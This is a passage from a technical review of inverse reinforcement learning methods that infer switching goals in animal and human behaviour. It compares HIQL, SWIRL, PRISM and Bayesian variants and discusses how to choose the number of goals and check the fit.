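Often an analyst wants a single segmentation, with a definite goal at every step. Picking the more probable goal at each step separately can give a poor one, since two neighbouring choices may be individually likely while the switch between them is rare or even impossible. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence as a whole. It follows the forward pass but replaces the sum with a maximum:

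$$M_1(j)=\rho_j\,\pi_j(a_1\mid s_1),\qquad M_t(j)=\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)\,\max_i M_{t-1}(i)\,\Lambda_{ij}$$

At each step the algorithm also records which $i$ gave the maximum. At the end, it takes the goal with the highest $M_T$ and traces the records back to the start.

In the corridor example, the most likely goal sequence given all five actions is W, W, H, H, H, with a probability of 0.42. The second most likely, with a probability of 0.24, is H throughout, in which both moves to the right are slips. After only three actions, the most likely sequence was still W, W, W. A plot of the Viterbi segmentation would show a sharp boundary after step 2 but not this uncertainty, so it is best read alongside the step-by-step probabilities.

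After EM has finished, Nguyen and colleagues run Viterbi to find the places where an agent tends to switch. An analyst can then examine those places to look for causes.

### Switching that depends on the place

So far the transition probabilities have been the same in every state. But a mouse is more likely to start heading home at the water port than halfway along a corridor, so Nguyen and colleagues let $\Lambda_{ij}$ depend on the state. In the 127-node labyrinth with two goals, a separate set of probabilities for every node would mean estimating 254 numbers instead of 2, and the data would contain few switches at most nodes. They estimate switching probabilities at all states, even unvisited ones, which is possible only if the model shares information between states, for instance through their features.

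Switching can also depend on something the agent sees only on arrival, such as the taxi's speed in Nguyen and colleagues' taxi experiment. When a reviewer asked why speed was not part of the reward, they replied that a driver observes the speed on a road only while driving along it. The driver therefore cannot use speeds on other roads to plan a route, so speed is left out of the reward used for planning, though it can still change which reward the driver follows next.

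The method needs the number of goals in advance, a set of state features whose weighted sum gives each reward, and the environment's transition probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues say an analyst could estimate the transition probabilities by counting what followed each action. They chose the number of goals by hand. For the taxis, they tried three rewards, found two of them similar, and reduced the number to two.

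Most of the computing time goes into planning. Each time gradient ascent changes a goal's reward weights, the method must solve for that goal's long-run values again, so the time grows in proportion to the number of goals, $K$. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* appears to be mistaken in describing the method as restricted to "linearly-solvable" environments, a special class in which planning reduces to linear equations. In their reply to reviewers, Nguyen and colleagues explain that they used an ordinary softmax policy, and they mention linearly solvable models only as a faster option.

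*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and place-dependent switching on a simulated 5-by-5 grid. The simulated agent's goal tended to switch to "home" after it visited the water and to "water" after it got home. Models with place-dependent switching recovered the segments of held-out trajectories accurately and consistently, while models with one fixed transition matrix were less accurate and varied more between runs. Since the agent was simulated to switch according to place, the test shows how much worse a model does when it ignores such a dependence, but not how common the dependence is in animals.

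### Letting the data set the number of goals

In 2014 Amit Surana and Kunal Srivastava proposed a Bayesian version that infers the number of goals along with the other unknowns. It uses the Dirichlet process, a prior over groupings that sets no upper limit on the number of groups. Suppose $n$ items already have groups, $n_k$ of them in group $k$. The next item joins group $k$ with probability $n_k/(n+c)$ and starts a new group with probability $c/(n+c)$. With $c=1$, a hundred items form about five groups on average under the prior, and the data can raise or lower that number. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an earlier method that uses the same prior to group whole trajectories by reward.

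Sorting steps one at a time like this ignores their order. Under this rule, a step in the middle of a long run towards the water is no more likely to belong to the water goal than a step anywhere else. Fitted models therefore tend to create redundant goals and switch rapidly between them.

A hidden Markov model with an unlimited number of states, the HDP-HMM, does take account of order. Each state has its own transition probabilities, and a shared list of overall popularities $b_j$ ties them together. Yet *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization* (2009) reports that this prior also leaves room for unrealistically fast switching among redundant states, which can make predictions worse. The paper's remedy is a bonus $\kappa$ for staying put. Before any data, state $j$ then has an expected persistence of

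$$\frac{c\,b_j+\kappa}{c+\kappa}$$

With $c=1$ and $b_j=0.3$, the expected persistence is 0.3 without a bonus and 0.93 with $\kappa=9$.

The sticky model was originally a tool for working out who speaks when in a recording with an unknown number of speakers. Surana and Srivastava replaced the speakers with reward functions. The model gives every speaker the same bonus for continuing, on the assumption that speakers talk for similar lengths of time. That assumption is less suitable for a mouse that drinks for a moment and then rests for an hour, although enough data would correct for it.

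An analyst using this version doesn't have to choose $K$ but must choose priors for the rewards, for $c$ and for $\kappa$, and these priors partly determine the inferred number of goals. The computation is also heavy, since Bayesian methods usually draw thousands of candidate solutions and need the long-run values for every candidate reward. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* warns that the problem could become intractable even with a moderate number of states. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, also write that Bayesian methods of this type scale poorly. Both papers come from the group that developed HIQL, and neither reports running Surana and Srivastava's method for comparison, so it is unclear how slow that method is in practice.

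### Hierarchical inverse Q-learning

HIQL goes back to a fixed number of goals and one transition matrix for all states. Its developers see the fixed number as partly an advantage, because it lets researchers choose how finely to divide the behaviour, but they also list handling an unknown number of goals as future work. EM runs as described above, with ten random starts and an initial persistence of about 0.95. The developers kept the start with the highest log-likelihood on the test data, which makes the reported test scores somewhat optimistic.

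The main novelty is the reward update, which uses two solvers from Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*. Both work backwards from the policy. Under a Boltzmann policy, the log probability of an action equals its long-run value plus a constant that is the same for all actions in that state. Subtracting the part of the value that comes from the future leaves the immediate reward:

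$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\max_{a'}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q(s',a')+c(s)$$

Take a state where the agent goes right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2, and suppose that both moves end the episode. The log probabilities differ by 1.39, so going right must earn 1.39 more than going left. If going right instead led to a place worth 1 more after discounting, only 0.39 of the difference would be immediate reward. (The maximum in the formula replaces the soft maximum of the earlier methods. The modelled agent acts noisily now but values the future as if it will always choose the best action from the next step on.)

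The closed-form solver, inverse action-value iteration, writes these relations as a small system of linear equations for each state. It needs the environment's transition probabilities and the probability of every action in every state. If the agent can never return to an earlier state, the solver starts at the final states and works backwards in one pass. A mouse in a maze can always turn round, so there the solver has to sweep through the states repeatedly until the values converge. Kalweit and colleagues still report speed-ups of up to several orders of magnitude over maximum entropy IRL, which has to plan again after each change to the reward.

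Sheng and colleagues see a drawback in HIQL: the work in its forward-backward passes grows with $K^2$, while in their own model it grows with $K$. The difference hardly matters with a handful of goals. When they ran their model, which uses the same closed-form solver, on labyrinth data with three goals, each round of EM took 0.03 seconds to estimate the goals and about 1.8 seconds to estimate the three rewards.

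The solver from Kalweit and colleagues returns one of many rewards that predict the same actions, although they write that it can recover the true reward. The equations hold for any value of $c(s)$, so each state has a constant that the data do not determine. This is the same ambiguity as that of the free function $f$.

HIQL also allows a separate reward for every pair of state and action, so for any set of action frequencies, some reward will reproduce them exactly. The fitted policy for a goal is then the frequency of each action in each state, weighted by the goal probabilities, and the reward re-expresses those frequencies. Accurate predictions therefore support HIQL's goals and policies but are weak evidence for its reward maps. The method of Nguyen and colleagues is more constrained because the same few feature weights must account for behaviour in every state.

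Rare actions also cause a problem, because an action that the agent never took is given a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Kalweit and colleagues suggest adding a small number to zero probabilities, but the reward for such an action then depends on the size of that number.

The model-free solver, inverse Q-learning, doesn't need the environment's transition probabilities. It goes through the recorded steps one at a time, updating a count of the actions taken in each state, which gives the action probabilities, and a running average of the discounted value of the next state. At each step, it then moves the reward, and then the long-run value, slightly towards the values these estimates imply. HIQL weights each step by the probability that the agent was pursuing the goal being fitted. The analyst has to choose three step sizes, and the agent has to visit each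 state often enough for the averages to be reliable.

HIQL's developers used this version for nine mice that chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave a reward at a time. They defined the state as the choices and outcomes of the last three trials, which gives 64 possible states, whereas five trials would give 1,024. Each mouse completed at least seven sessions of about 87 trials, so the longer history could have left only five or six trials per state across all nine mice. In the developers' tests with a single goal, models that used histories longer than three trials predicted held-out choices less well.

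## Letting past experience decide when the goal changes

Under HIQL, a mouse that has just set out for water is as likely to turn back as one that has searched for fifty steps. But thirst, fatigue and frustration build up. A mouse that has drunk ten times is more likely to leave the port than one that has drunk once, even though both are in the same place with the same goal. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* ends with a plan to relax this memoryless assumption.

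### What a constant switching probability misses

With a constant switching probability, goal durations follow a geometric distribution, so one step is the most common duration and each longer one is rarer by the same factor. With a persistence of 0.9, a tenth of goals last a single step, while about one in eight lasts more than twenty. Fitting can change the average duration but not the geometric shape.

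Joo, Bertrand and colleagues (2013), in *Hidden Markov Models*, tried a remedy, the semi-Markov model, on data from Peruvian anchovy boats. The model gives each activity its own distribution of durations, which can have any shape. They had hourly satellite positions for 242 trips, and observers on board had recorded when each boat was cruising, searching or fishing. The model identified the right activity at 80% of steps, significantly better than an ordinary hidden Markov model. But the observers' records let the team measure durations directly, and nobody can do that for a mouse's goals. A semi-Markov model also responds only to how long a goal has lasted, so an hour of failed searching has the same effect as an hour of steady drinking.

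An experiment on hungry and thirsty mice suggests that the memoryless model is a better approximation than one might expect. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) let 15 mice choose repeatedly between food and water. The mice chose in long bouts, about 16 choices on average, and the bout lengths matched a geometric distribution. The previous choice predicted the next one better than the mouse's current needs did. However, the chance of repeating a choice fell by about 15 percentage points as the opposing need rose from its lowest level to its highest. Even a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would halve the average bout, from ten choices to five. A model with one fixed transition matrix would average over these levels of need.

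### Adding history to the switches and the rewards

Switching IRL (SWIRL), the method of Ke and colleagues, adds history in two places. The first is the goal transition model, where the probability $\Lambda_{ij}(s)$ of moving from goal $i$ to goal $j$ depends on the current state, as it does in the method of Nguyen and colleagues. Ke and colleagues argue that a mouse still near the port has probably just drunk and will want something else, whereas a mouse far from it has probably been away for some time and may be thirsty again. Location is therefore a rough substitute for the time since the last drink. Switching is still memoryless while the animal stays put, so a mouse that has rested at home for a minute has the same switching probability as one that has rested there for an hour.

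The reward can also depend on the last $L$ states instead of only the present one. If $h_t=(s_{t-L+1},\dots,s_t)$ is this short history, goal $k$ has a reward $r_k(h_t,a_t)$ and a policy $\pi_k(a_t\mid h_t)$. With $L=2$, arriving at the water port can be worth more than staying there. Ke and colleagues describe SWIRL as the first IRL model with history-dependent rewards, although HIQL had achieved a similar effect in the two-spout task by defining the state as the last three trials.

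Ordinary planning still works if the model treats each history as a single state of a larger Markov decision process. Moving to a new state drops the oldest entry from the history and adds the newest. Soft value iteration on these larger states gives the policies, and the forward-backward algorithm gives the goal probabilities $w_t(k)$ as before. It also gives the probability $w_t(i,j)$ that the agent had goal $i$ at step $t$ and goal $j$ at the next step. EM then maximises

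$$\sum_k w_1(k)\log\rho_k+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_k w_t(k)\log\pi_k(a_t\mid h_t)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{i,j}w_t(i,j)\log\Lambda_{ij}(s_t)$$

summed over all trajectories. (The full objective also contains the probabilities of the starting state and of the environment's own transitions, which don't affect the rewards.) The starting probabilities appear only in the first term, the rewards only in the second and the switching probabilities only in the third, so EM can update each part without the others. The reward update is the expensive one. It computes how a small change in each reward would alter the policy by tracing the effect back through 100 rounds of soft value iteration.

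Ke and colleagues separate the two kinds of history with four versions of the model, labelled I-1, I-2, S-1 and S-2. The letter shows whether switching is independent of the state (I) or depends on it (S), and the number is $L$. I-1 has the same structure as HIQL, and S-1 has the same structure as the model by Nguyen and colleagues, so both serve as baselines. Comparing the versions on held-out data tests which kind of dependence a recording contains.

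SWIRL is also closely related to the autoregressive hidden Markov model, a standard tool for segmenting animal behaviour. Each hidden mode in that model has its own rule for how one state leads to the next, with no reward or planning. Ke and colleagues show that SWIRL with $L=1$ takes the same form when every action has one certain outcome and no two actions lead to the same next state. The remaining difference is that SWIRL's policies must come from planning with some reward, but any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability meets that condition if the reward can depend on the action.

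(An older method for robots has the same acronym. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *SWIRL*, split a long task into shorter ones wherever the motion changes in a consistent way across demonstrations, then learn a local reward for each part. Their "sequential windowed" IRL is a different algorithm.)

### A grid where water pays once per visit

Ke and colleagues tested the four versions on the 5-by-5 grid described earlier, where the agent alternates between water and home. The agent receives the water reward only once per visit, so it must leave the water cell and come back to get another. They simulated 200 trajectories of 500 steps each.

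A reward function that depends only on the current cell cannot represent a bonus for entering it. Suppose the water cell is worth 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.95. An agent that stayed there forever would collect a discounted total of 20, so the model predicts that an agent with the "water" goal will stay. Under the true reward, staying is worth nothing, and an agent that still wants water should step off the cell and back on. The fitted reward has to compromise between explaining why the agent hurries to the cell and why it doesn't stay.

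Only S-2, the version with both kinds of dependence, recovered the rewards accurately. This was expected, because the team had built both kinds into the simulated agent. The S-1 result is more informative because its segments were accurate but its rewards were not, so a convincing segmentation is not evidence that the reward maps are correct. I-2 could represent the true rewards, but it used one switching probability for all cells, and errors in its segments would have mixed steps from one goal into the reward of the other.

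The simulation also supplied plenty of data, with 100,000 decisions on a grid that has only 105 possible pairs of successive cells, or about 950 per pair. Ke and colleagues tested S-2's robustness by scrambling a growing share of the states and actions in the training data. Accuracy was high with less than 10% scrambled, reasonable up to 30% and worse beyond that. When they replaced soft value iteration with a model-free solver, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.737 with the true ones, and the reward maps were noisier but still had their high values in the right places.

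Rewards that depend on two states have a cost that the simulation doesn't reveal. A reward that depends only on the present state rules out most choices of the free function $f$, but a reward on pairs of states allows all of them again. For any $f$, the reward

$$r'(s_t,s_{t-1})=r(s_t,s_{t-1})+f(s_t)-\tfrac{1}{\gamma}f(s_{t-1})$$

produces exactly the same behaviour as $r$, because the added terms cancel as before. The likelihood alone therefore cannot explain the good match in the grid. The starting values of the reward, and the path that the optimiser takes from them, presumably helped.

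### The price of a longer memory

The number of possible histories grows quickly with $L$. For the 127-node labyrinth, $L=2$ gives $127^2=16{,}129$ pairs of nodes, and $L=4$ gives about 260 million sequences. Sheng and colleagues cite the number for $L=2$ as the reason SWIRL can use only a short memory.

The figure overstates the problem for this labyrinth. The maze branches like a tree, with 126 passages connecting its 127 nodes, so a mouse that always moves to a neighbouring node can produce only 252 different pairs of nodes and about 1,500 different sequences of four. Ke and colleagues fitted a version with $L=4$ in two to three hours on a graphics processor, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for $L=2$. They could hardly have processed a table of 260 million histories in that time, so their program presumably left out most of the impossible ones.

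But the number of feasible histories still more than doubles with each added step, and thirst depends on far more than four steps. If a mouse last drank 100 steps ago, no practical value of $L$ will include the drink. A longer window would also leave SWIRL's switching rule unchanged, because $\Lambda_{ij}(s)$ depends only on the present state and goal. The window affects what the mouse does while it has a goal, but it affects the timing of switches only indirectly, by changing which goal best explains each action.

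### A recurrent network in place of the transition matrix

Sheng and colleagues' Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model (PRISM) replaces the goal transition model with a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of past observations from each step to the next as a list of numbers. At step $t$ the network takes in the latest observation, updates its summary and outputs a probability $f_t(k)$ for each goal $k$. Nobody has to choose in advance how much of the past to include or what to count. In principle the network can learn to track drinks, time since the last drink or failed attempts, if any of these helps to explain the actions. The network is small, with about 50,000 adjustable parameters.

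Under PRISM, the probability of the recorded actions together with one sequence of goals is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}f_t(z_t)\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

No factor links one goal to the next. Once the network has produced its outputs, the goals at different steps are independent of each other, and the estimate for each step needs only that step's output and action:

$$w_t(k)=\frac{f_t(k)\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_t(j)\,\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

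In the earlier corridor example, a mouse goes right with probability 0.8 if it wants water and 0.2 if it wants to go home. Suppose the network gives water a probability of 0.7 and the mouse then goes left. The weight is $0.7\times0.2=0.14$ for water and $0.3\times0.8=0.24$ for home, so after normalizing, the probability of water falls to 0.37. The forward-backward algorithm would revise this figure using later moves, but PRISM does not. Later actions can affect it only through training, by changing the network or the policies.

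The calculation never involves pairs of goals, so the work per step grows with $K$ instead of $K^2$. Sheng and colleagues also prove that the EM update splits exactly into separate problems. One is to train the network's outputs to match the current goal probabilities by maximising $\sum_t\sum_k w_t(k)\log f_t(k)$. The others are weighted IRL problems, one per goal, as in HIQL.

Because nothing in the model makes a goal persist, its estimates can switch rapidly between goals. Sheng and colleagues therefore add two optional penalties on changes in the network's output. The first is proportional to the size of the change, so with two goals, one jump from 0.9 to 0.1 gets the same penalty as eight steps of 0.1. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 1.76 for the jump but totals only 0.22 for the eight small steps,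 so it favours gradual change, as the random walk in DIRL does. Sheng and colleagues used both penalties for the labyrinth and neither in their other experiments.

PRISM's prediction scores are hard to interpret because, in the grid and the labyrinth, the network's input at step $t$ includes $a_t$, the action the model is supposed to predict. In the corridor, a network could learn to output "water" whenever its input is "right" and "home" whenever its input is "left". Every action would then get a probability of 0.8, even if the mouse moved at random, and the probabilities of the two actions would add up to 1.6 instead of 1. If the held-out score uses these outputs, as the model's equations imply, it will be too high. This could account for some or all of PRISM's advantage over SWIRL on the labyrinth recordings. Giving the network the previous action instead would fix the problem.

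### A test with accumulating frustration

Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated agent whose switching depends on its past. The agent tries to cross a 5-by-5 grid to the far corner, and 90% of its moves succeed. It meets barriers on the way, and a hidden counter $c$ goes up by one each time. The probability that it switches goals, at first by giving up and heading back to the start, is

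$$\min(0.15c,\;0.9)$$

and the counter returns to zero after a switch. HIQL's developers had used a similar grid, but there every barrier hit carried the same 30% chance of switching.

If the agent decides at each hit whether to give up, it gives up at the first hit 15% of the time and takes about 2.9 hits on average. It persists beyond five hits 3% of the time. A memoryless model with the same average would predict giving up at the first hit 34% of the time and persisting beyond five hits 13% of the time.

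The team generated 1,024 trajectories and fitted each model five times, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. Because they knew the true rewards, they could score each recovered policy by its value error, the average gap over all cells between the true reward the agent's own policy would collect and what the recovered policy would collect. The ± figures show the spread across the five fits.

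| Model | Value error, far corner | Value error, return to start |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two goals | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| HIQL, two goals | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| HIQL's reward solver, one goal | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL, one goal | 5.32 ± 0.00 | 6.67 ± 0.00 |

PRISM did slightly better than HIQL on both goals. The gap for the far corner is 0.11, well within PRISM's spread of 0.37, and the gap for the return to the start is 0.52, only a little more than either model's spread. Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both goals, yet in their results a single fixed reward did better on the far corner. That is plausible if most steps head there, since a single reward then fits mainly those steps and is estimated from all the data. On the return trip, where a second goal should help most, PRISM's error was only 17% below that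 of the same solver with one goal.

The comparison also does not isolate the value of memory. The barriers are in particular cells, so switching depends on place as well as on the counter, and HIQL's single transition matrix ignores both. PRISM's network takes the agent's position as input, so it could beat HIQL by learning where switches happen without counting hits. The grid experiment did not include a model with place-dependent switching but no memory, such as SWIRL's S-1, which would have separated the two explanations. The most direct evidence for memory is a single trajectory that Sheng and colleagues plot, in which PRISM's goal probabilities follow the hidden counter and change sharply after repeated hits.

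### What each method gives up

SWIRL lacks a long memory, but it includes an explicit probability of moving from one goal to the next at each place. An analyst can look up how likely a mouse at the water port is to switch to the goal of going home, and can simulate new goal sequences from the fitted model. PRISM can use a long memory but has no such probability. An analyst could count the switches in its output, but those counts would describe one set of estimates and not be part of the model.

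The difference also affects how to interpret uncertainty. Suppose both methods give water and home a probability of one half at each of ten successive steps. In SWIRL with a persistence of 0.9 everywhere, the mouse probably has one goal for most of that time, but the observer doesn't know which. The expected number of switches is about one. In PRISM, the goal at each step is independent of the others, so the expected number is between four and five.

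PRISM also works only on complete recordings, although this limitation is less fundamental. Its recurrent network reads only the past, so once trained it could label new steps as they arrive. But Sheng and colleagues designed and tested the method for analysis after the fact, and they write that it cannot monitor an agent's goals in real time. To make that possible, they suggest restoring a link between successive goals, so that the probability of each new goal depends on the previous goal and the previous observation. In their preliminary experiments, such a version had a similar log-likelihood, but its reward maps were harder to interpret. They conclude that the link needs careful design to keep the rewards meaningful.

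## Choosing the number of goals and checking the fit

Most switching models require the number of goals, $K$, to be set before fitting. Researchers usually fit models with one goal, then two, then three, and compare the results. Adding a goal rarely worsens the fit to the training data, because the larger model can match the smaller one by leaving the new goal unused. A fair comparison therefore requires data not used for fitting or a penalty for model size.

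### Why the usual scores ask for too many goals

Held-out log-likelihood is computed on data not used for fitting, typically a fifth of the trajectories. Ke et al. and Sheng et al. both used 238 labyrinth trajectories from ten mice, so splitting by trajectory would usually put the same mouse in both the training and test sets. An extra goal that captures one mouse's habits would then raise the held-out score. Holding out whole animals would prevent this.

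The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses a penalty instead:

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L+p\log T$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the training data under the fitted model, $p$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of observations. We choose the model with the lowest BIC, so each extra parameter must raise $\log L$ by at least $\tfrac12\log T$. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) replaces $\log T$ with 2, which penalizes parameters less when $T \ge 8$. AIC is meant for choosing a model that predicts new data well, whereas BIC is meant for finding the model most likely to be true. With large samples, AIC agrees with cross-validation, which repeats the held-out test over several splits of the data.

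Both criteria assume that at least one of the candidate models is close to the truth. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) simulated data that violate this assumption. They started from a model with two hidden states and added features common in animal data, such as outliers, differences between individuals and non-geometric state durations. AIC and BIC tended to select more than two states because the extra states absorbed structure that the candidate models left out.

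Duplicate goals can appear in the same way. Suppose a mouse usually explores for about thirty steps, which a constant switching probability cannot reproduce. Two "explore" goals with identical rewards, one following the other, fit that duration better than one. The likelihood rises even though the mouse has only one reason to explore. A nonparametric prior like Surana and Srivastava's can also add duplicates, because it admits a new goal when the gain in likelihood is large enough. Its bonus for keeping the same goal discourages rapid switching but does not remove duplicates that last a long time.

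Pohle and colleagues also tried the integrated completed likelihood, which scores the data together with the single most probable sequence of states. It was much less prone to adding states. However, it favors models whose states are clearly different, and in earlier simulations it sometimes selected too few. That could be a problem in a maze, where a mouse in a side branch must leave by the same route whether it wants water or home. Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal rule would work everywhere, and recommend using the criteria as guidance, alongside the aim of the study, expert knowledge and checks of the fitted model.

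### A score that keeps rising

Sheng and colleagues fitted PRISM with one to six goals to the labyrinth recordings and to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm remotely. For the robot, they grouped camera images into 2,048 states and movements into 32 actions. The table gives the held-out log-likelihood per action.

| Goals | Labyrinth | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
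| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

In the labyrinth, the typical probability of a recorded action rises from 42% to 59%, and for the robot it rises from 8% to 44%. Ordinary overfitting does not explain the increase, because the training scores are only slightly better than the held-out ones (with six goals, by 0.009 in the labyrinth and 0.066 for the robot).

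Sheng and colleagues chose three goals for the labyrinth. They argue that the task has two obvious events, finding water and going home, that exploration accounts for the third goal, and that the score levels off from four goals. However, the score still rises by 0.059, 0.041 and 0.024 with the fourth, fifth and sixth goals. They chose four goals for the robot and could label them approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. With five or more, the segments became too short to interpret, and the new goals captured brief adjustments of the gripper. The team thus chose four because those labels were useful, and the data do not show that the operators had four goals.

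Taking the scores at face value, selection by BIC would not have given three goals for the labyrinth either. The training set has about 95,200 actions, so BIC requires a log-likelihood gain of 5.7 for each added parameter. The sixth goal adds about 2,390. Its reward table has 508 entries, one for each node and action, which would require a gain of 2,910, so the sixth goal fails. But only three of the four action probabilities at each node are free to vary. Counting 381 parameters instead lowers the requirement to 2,180, and the sixth goal passes. Including the roughly 130 extra weights in the network's output layer makes it fail again. The fifth goal passes under all of these counts.

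The length of the recording also affects how many goals BIC selects. With 508 parameters per goal, adding a goal must raise the log-likelihood by 0.03 per action in a recording of 95,200 actions, but by 0.64 in one of 3,200. This may help explain why BIC selected only two goals in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, which used a much smaller selection of short trips by the same mice. In the two-spout task, BIC allowed either two or three goals, and HIQL's developers chose three because it made more biological sense.

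Ke and colleagues also relied on judgement. Their score on the labyrinth data rose up to four goals, but the fourth mainly split "explore" into two goals with similar reward maps, so they presented three for simplicity. For a second dataset of mice in an empty arena, they chose five goals because the score levelled off there. Five was the largest number they tried, so they could not tell whether a sixth would help.

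### Does PRISM see the answer?

Sheng and colleagues report a held-out score of −0.65 for PRISM in the labyrinth and −0.73 for SWIRL. The two numbers do not appear to measure the same thing. SWIRL's score comes from the forward pass, which predicts each action from what came before it:

$$P(a_t\mid\text{past},s_t)=\sum_k P(z_t=k\mid\text{past})\,\pi_k(a_t\mid h_t)$$

The goal probabilities on the right do not use $a_t$, so the predictions for the possible actions add up to 1. PRISM replaces the goal probabilities with its network's output $f_t(k)$, and in the labyrinth the network's input includes $a_t$. Sheng and colleagues give no formula for the held-out score, so they may have corrected for this, but there is no sign of it in their method.

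PRISM's lead of 0.08 means it gives a typical action about 8% more probability than SWIRL does. Even a small leak could produce a difference of that size. The best evidence against a large effect is a preliminary version of PRISM in which the goal depends on the previous observation instead. Sheng and colleagues call its log-likelihood comparable to PRISM's but give no figures, and they might still call it comparable if it were 0.08 lower.

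A leak would also distort the choice of $K$. With as many goals as actions, each goal could stand for one action, and the network could choose the goal that matches the action in its input. The gains shrink beyond four goals in the labyrinth, which has four actions, but the score shows no sign of levelling off for the robot, which has 32. A leak would produce this pattern, but so would more varied behaviour, and the robot's network may have taken image features as input instead of actions.

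Anyone with the fitted model could correct the score without retraining. At each step, one would feed the network every possible action in turn, holding the past fixed, and compute

$$g(a)=\sum_k f_t(k;s_t,a)\,\pi_k(a\mid s_t),\qquad P(a)=\frac{g(a)}{\sum_{a'}g(a')}$$

In the earlier corridor example, the network just copies the mouse's move, and both moves score 0.8. Dividing each score by their total gives each move a probability of one half, which is correct for a mouse that moves at random.

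### Restarts, labels and noise

A poor fit with three goals can score lower than a good fit with two, so each $K$ needs several random starts before any comparison. If each start has a 10% chance of reaching the best solution, ten starts all miss it 35% of the time and twenty all miss it 12% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues reported 15 starts to reviewers and 20 in their published paper. They chose among the starts by EM's objective, which doesn't use the test data.

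One of Sheng and colleagues' fits appears to have failed. A version of PRISM that uses a Transformer, with three goals, scored −0.8707 on held-out labyrinth data, the same to four decimal places as the standard version with one goal. The three goals had presumably collapsed into one.

Duplicate goals, like the third taxi reward that Nguyen and colleagues dropped, are a milder symptom. A duplicate can mean that $K$ is too large or that EM got stuck and missed a different goal. Running EM from more starting points helps to tell which. The team's score could not have shown which was true, because they computed it over all 59 taxi trips, including those used for fitting. An extra reward would tend to raise that score whether or not the drivers had a third intention.

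Comparing fits also requires matching their goals, since EM numbers them arbitrarily. Three goals can be ordered in 6 ways and five in 120, and an analyst can choose the order that makes the policies agree best. Policies are safer to compare than rewards because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. In a simulation, an analyst can instead match the inferred segments to the true ones, but choosing the best match inflates the measured accuracy. With two equally common goals, random labels are right about half the time, and picking the better of the two orders can only raise that accuracy.

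The HIQL paper largely avoids the matching problem by starting each animal's fit from the pooled fit. It predicts that this will be especially useful when animals differ more than those in its own data. But a shared start is also riskiest then, because the fit for an animal with an unusual goal may settle near the group's solution. Refitting each animal from a few independent starting points would show whether this has happened.

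Noise tests measure how quickly a fit deteriorates as the data get worse. In Ke and colleagues' scrambling test, SWIRL tolerated having up to 30% of the states and actions permuted. They conclude that the method suits real recordings, which often contain errors. The test supports this for scattered errors, which partly cancel over many trajectories. It provides little evidence about errors that do not cancel, such as those caused by a camera that keeps losing the mouse in one corner or a mouse that slows down as it tires. These are closer to the features that produced unnecessary states in Pohle and colleagues' simulations.

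### Good prediction, wrong reward

A model can predict well and still have the wrong rewards, even with the right number of goals and a fair score. In Sheng and colleagues' frustration grid, PRISM had a higher held-out log-likelihood than the single fixed reward but also a higher value error for the far corner.

HIQL's developers found a similar reversal in their own grid. HIQL predicted actions better than DIRL, but DIRL with a well-chosen drift size had a lower value error for the far corner (2.97, against 5.58 for HIQL). HIQL had the lower error for the other goal. These numbers are not comparable with those for the frustration grid, because HIQL's developers squared the errors before averaging and Sheng and colleagues did not. In the simulation by Ke and colleagues, all four switching models predicted better than a model with a fixed reward, but only one recovered the rewards accurately.

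One reason is that log-likelihood weights each cell by how often the agent visits it, while value error weights all cells equally. Adding a second goal can improve predictions along a frequently visited route but leave too little data to estimate the reward elsewhere.

Rare actions can also cause a large error in estimated value with only a small loss in log-likelihood. Suppose an agent takes a wrong turn 1% of the time and the model predicts 0.1%. The average loss in log-likelihood is only 0.014 per action, less than the gain from adding the sixth goal in the labyrinth. But in a Boltzmann policy, the ratio of two actions' probabilities determines the difference in their values, so the model overstates the difference in long-run value between the right and wrong turns by 2.3.

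A reviewer of Nguyen and colleagues' paper raised this problem in 2015. The team measured performance by average log-likelihood, which their algorithm also maximises. The reviewer thought it would be more relevant to optimise the recovered reward and measure the value of the resulting policy. Nguyen and colleagues replied that this requires the true reward, which is often unavailable for real data, whereas log-likelihood needs only the recorded trajectories.

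The reply is sound for the taxis but not for the two simulated grids, where the team had set the true rewards. In the published paper, they add that log-likelihood inherently reflects how well the algorithm learns the rewards and the switches between them, and that maximising it brings the model's distribution of trajectories as close as possible to the expert's. That is a good argument for using log-likelihood to measure prediction. But two rewards that produce the same trajectories get the same score, so log-likelihood cannot show which of them the expert had.

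### A sequence of checks

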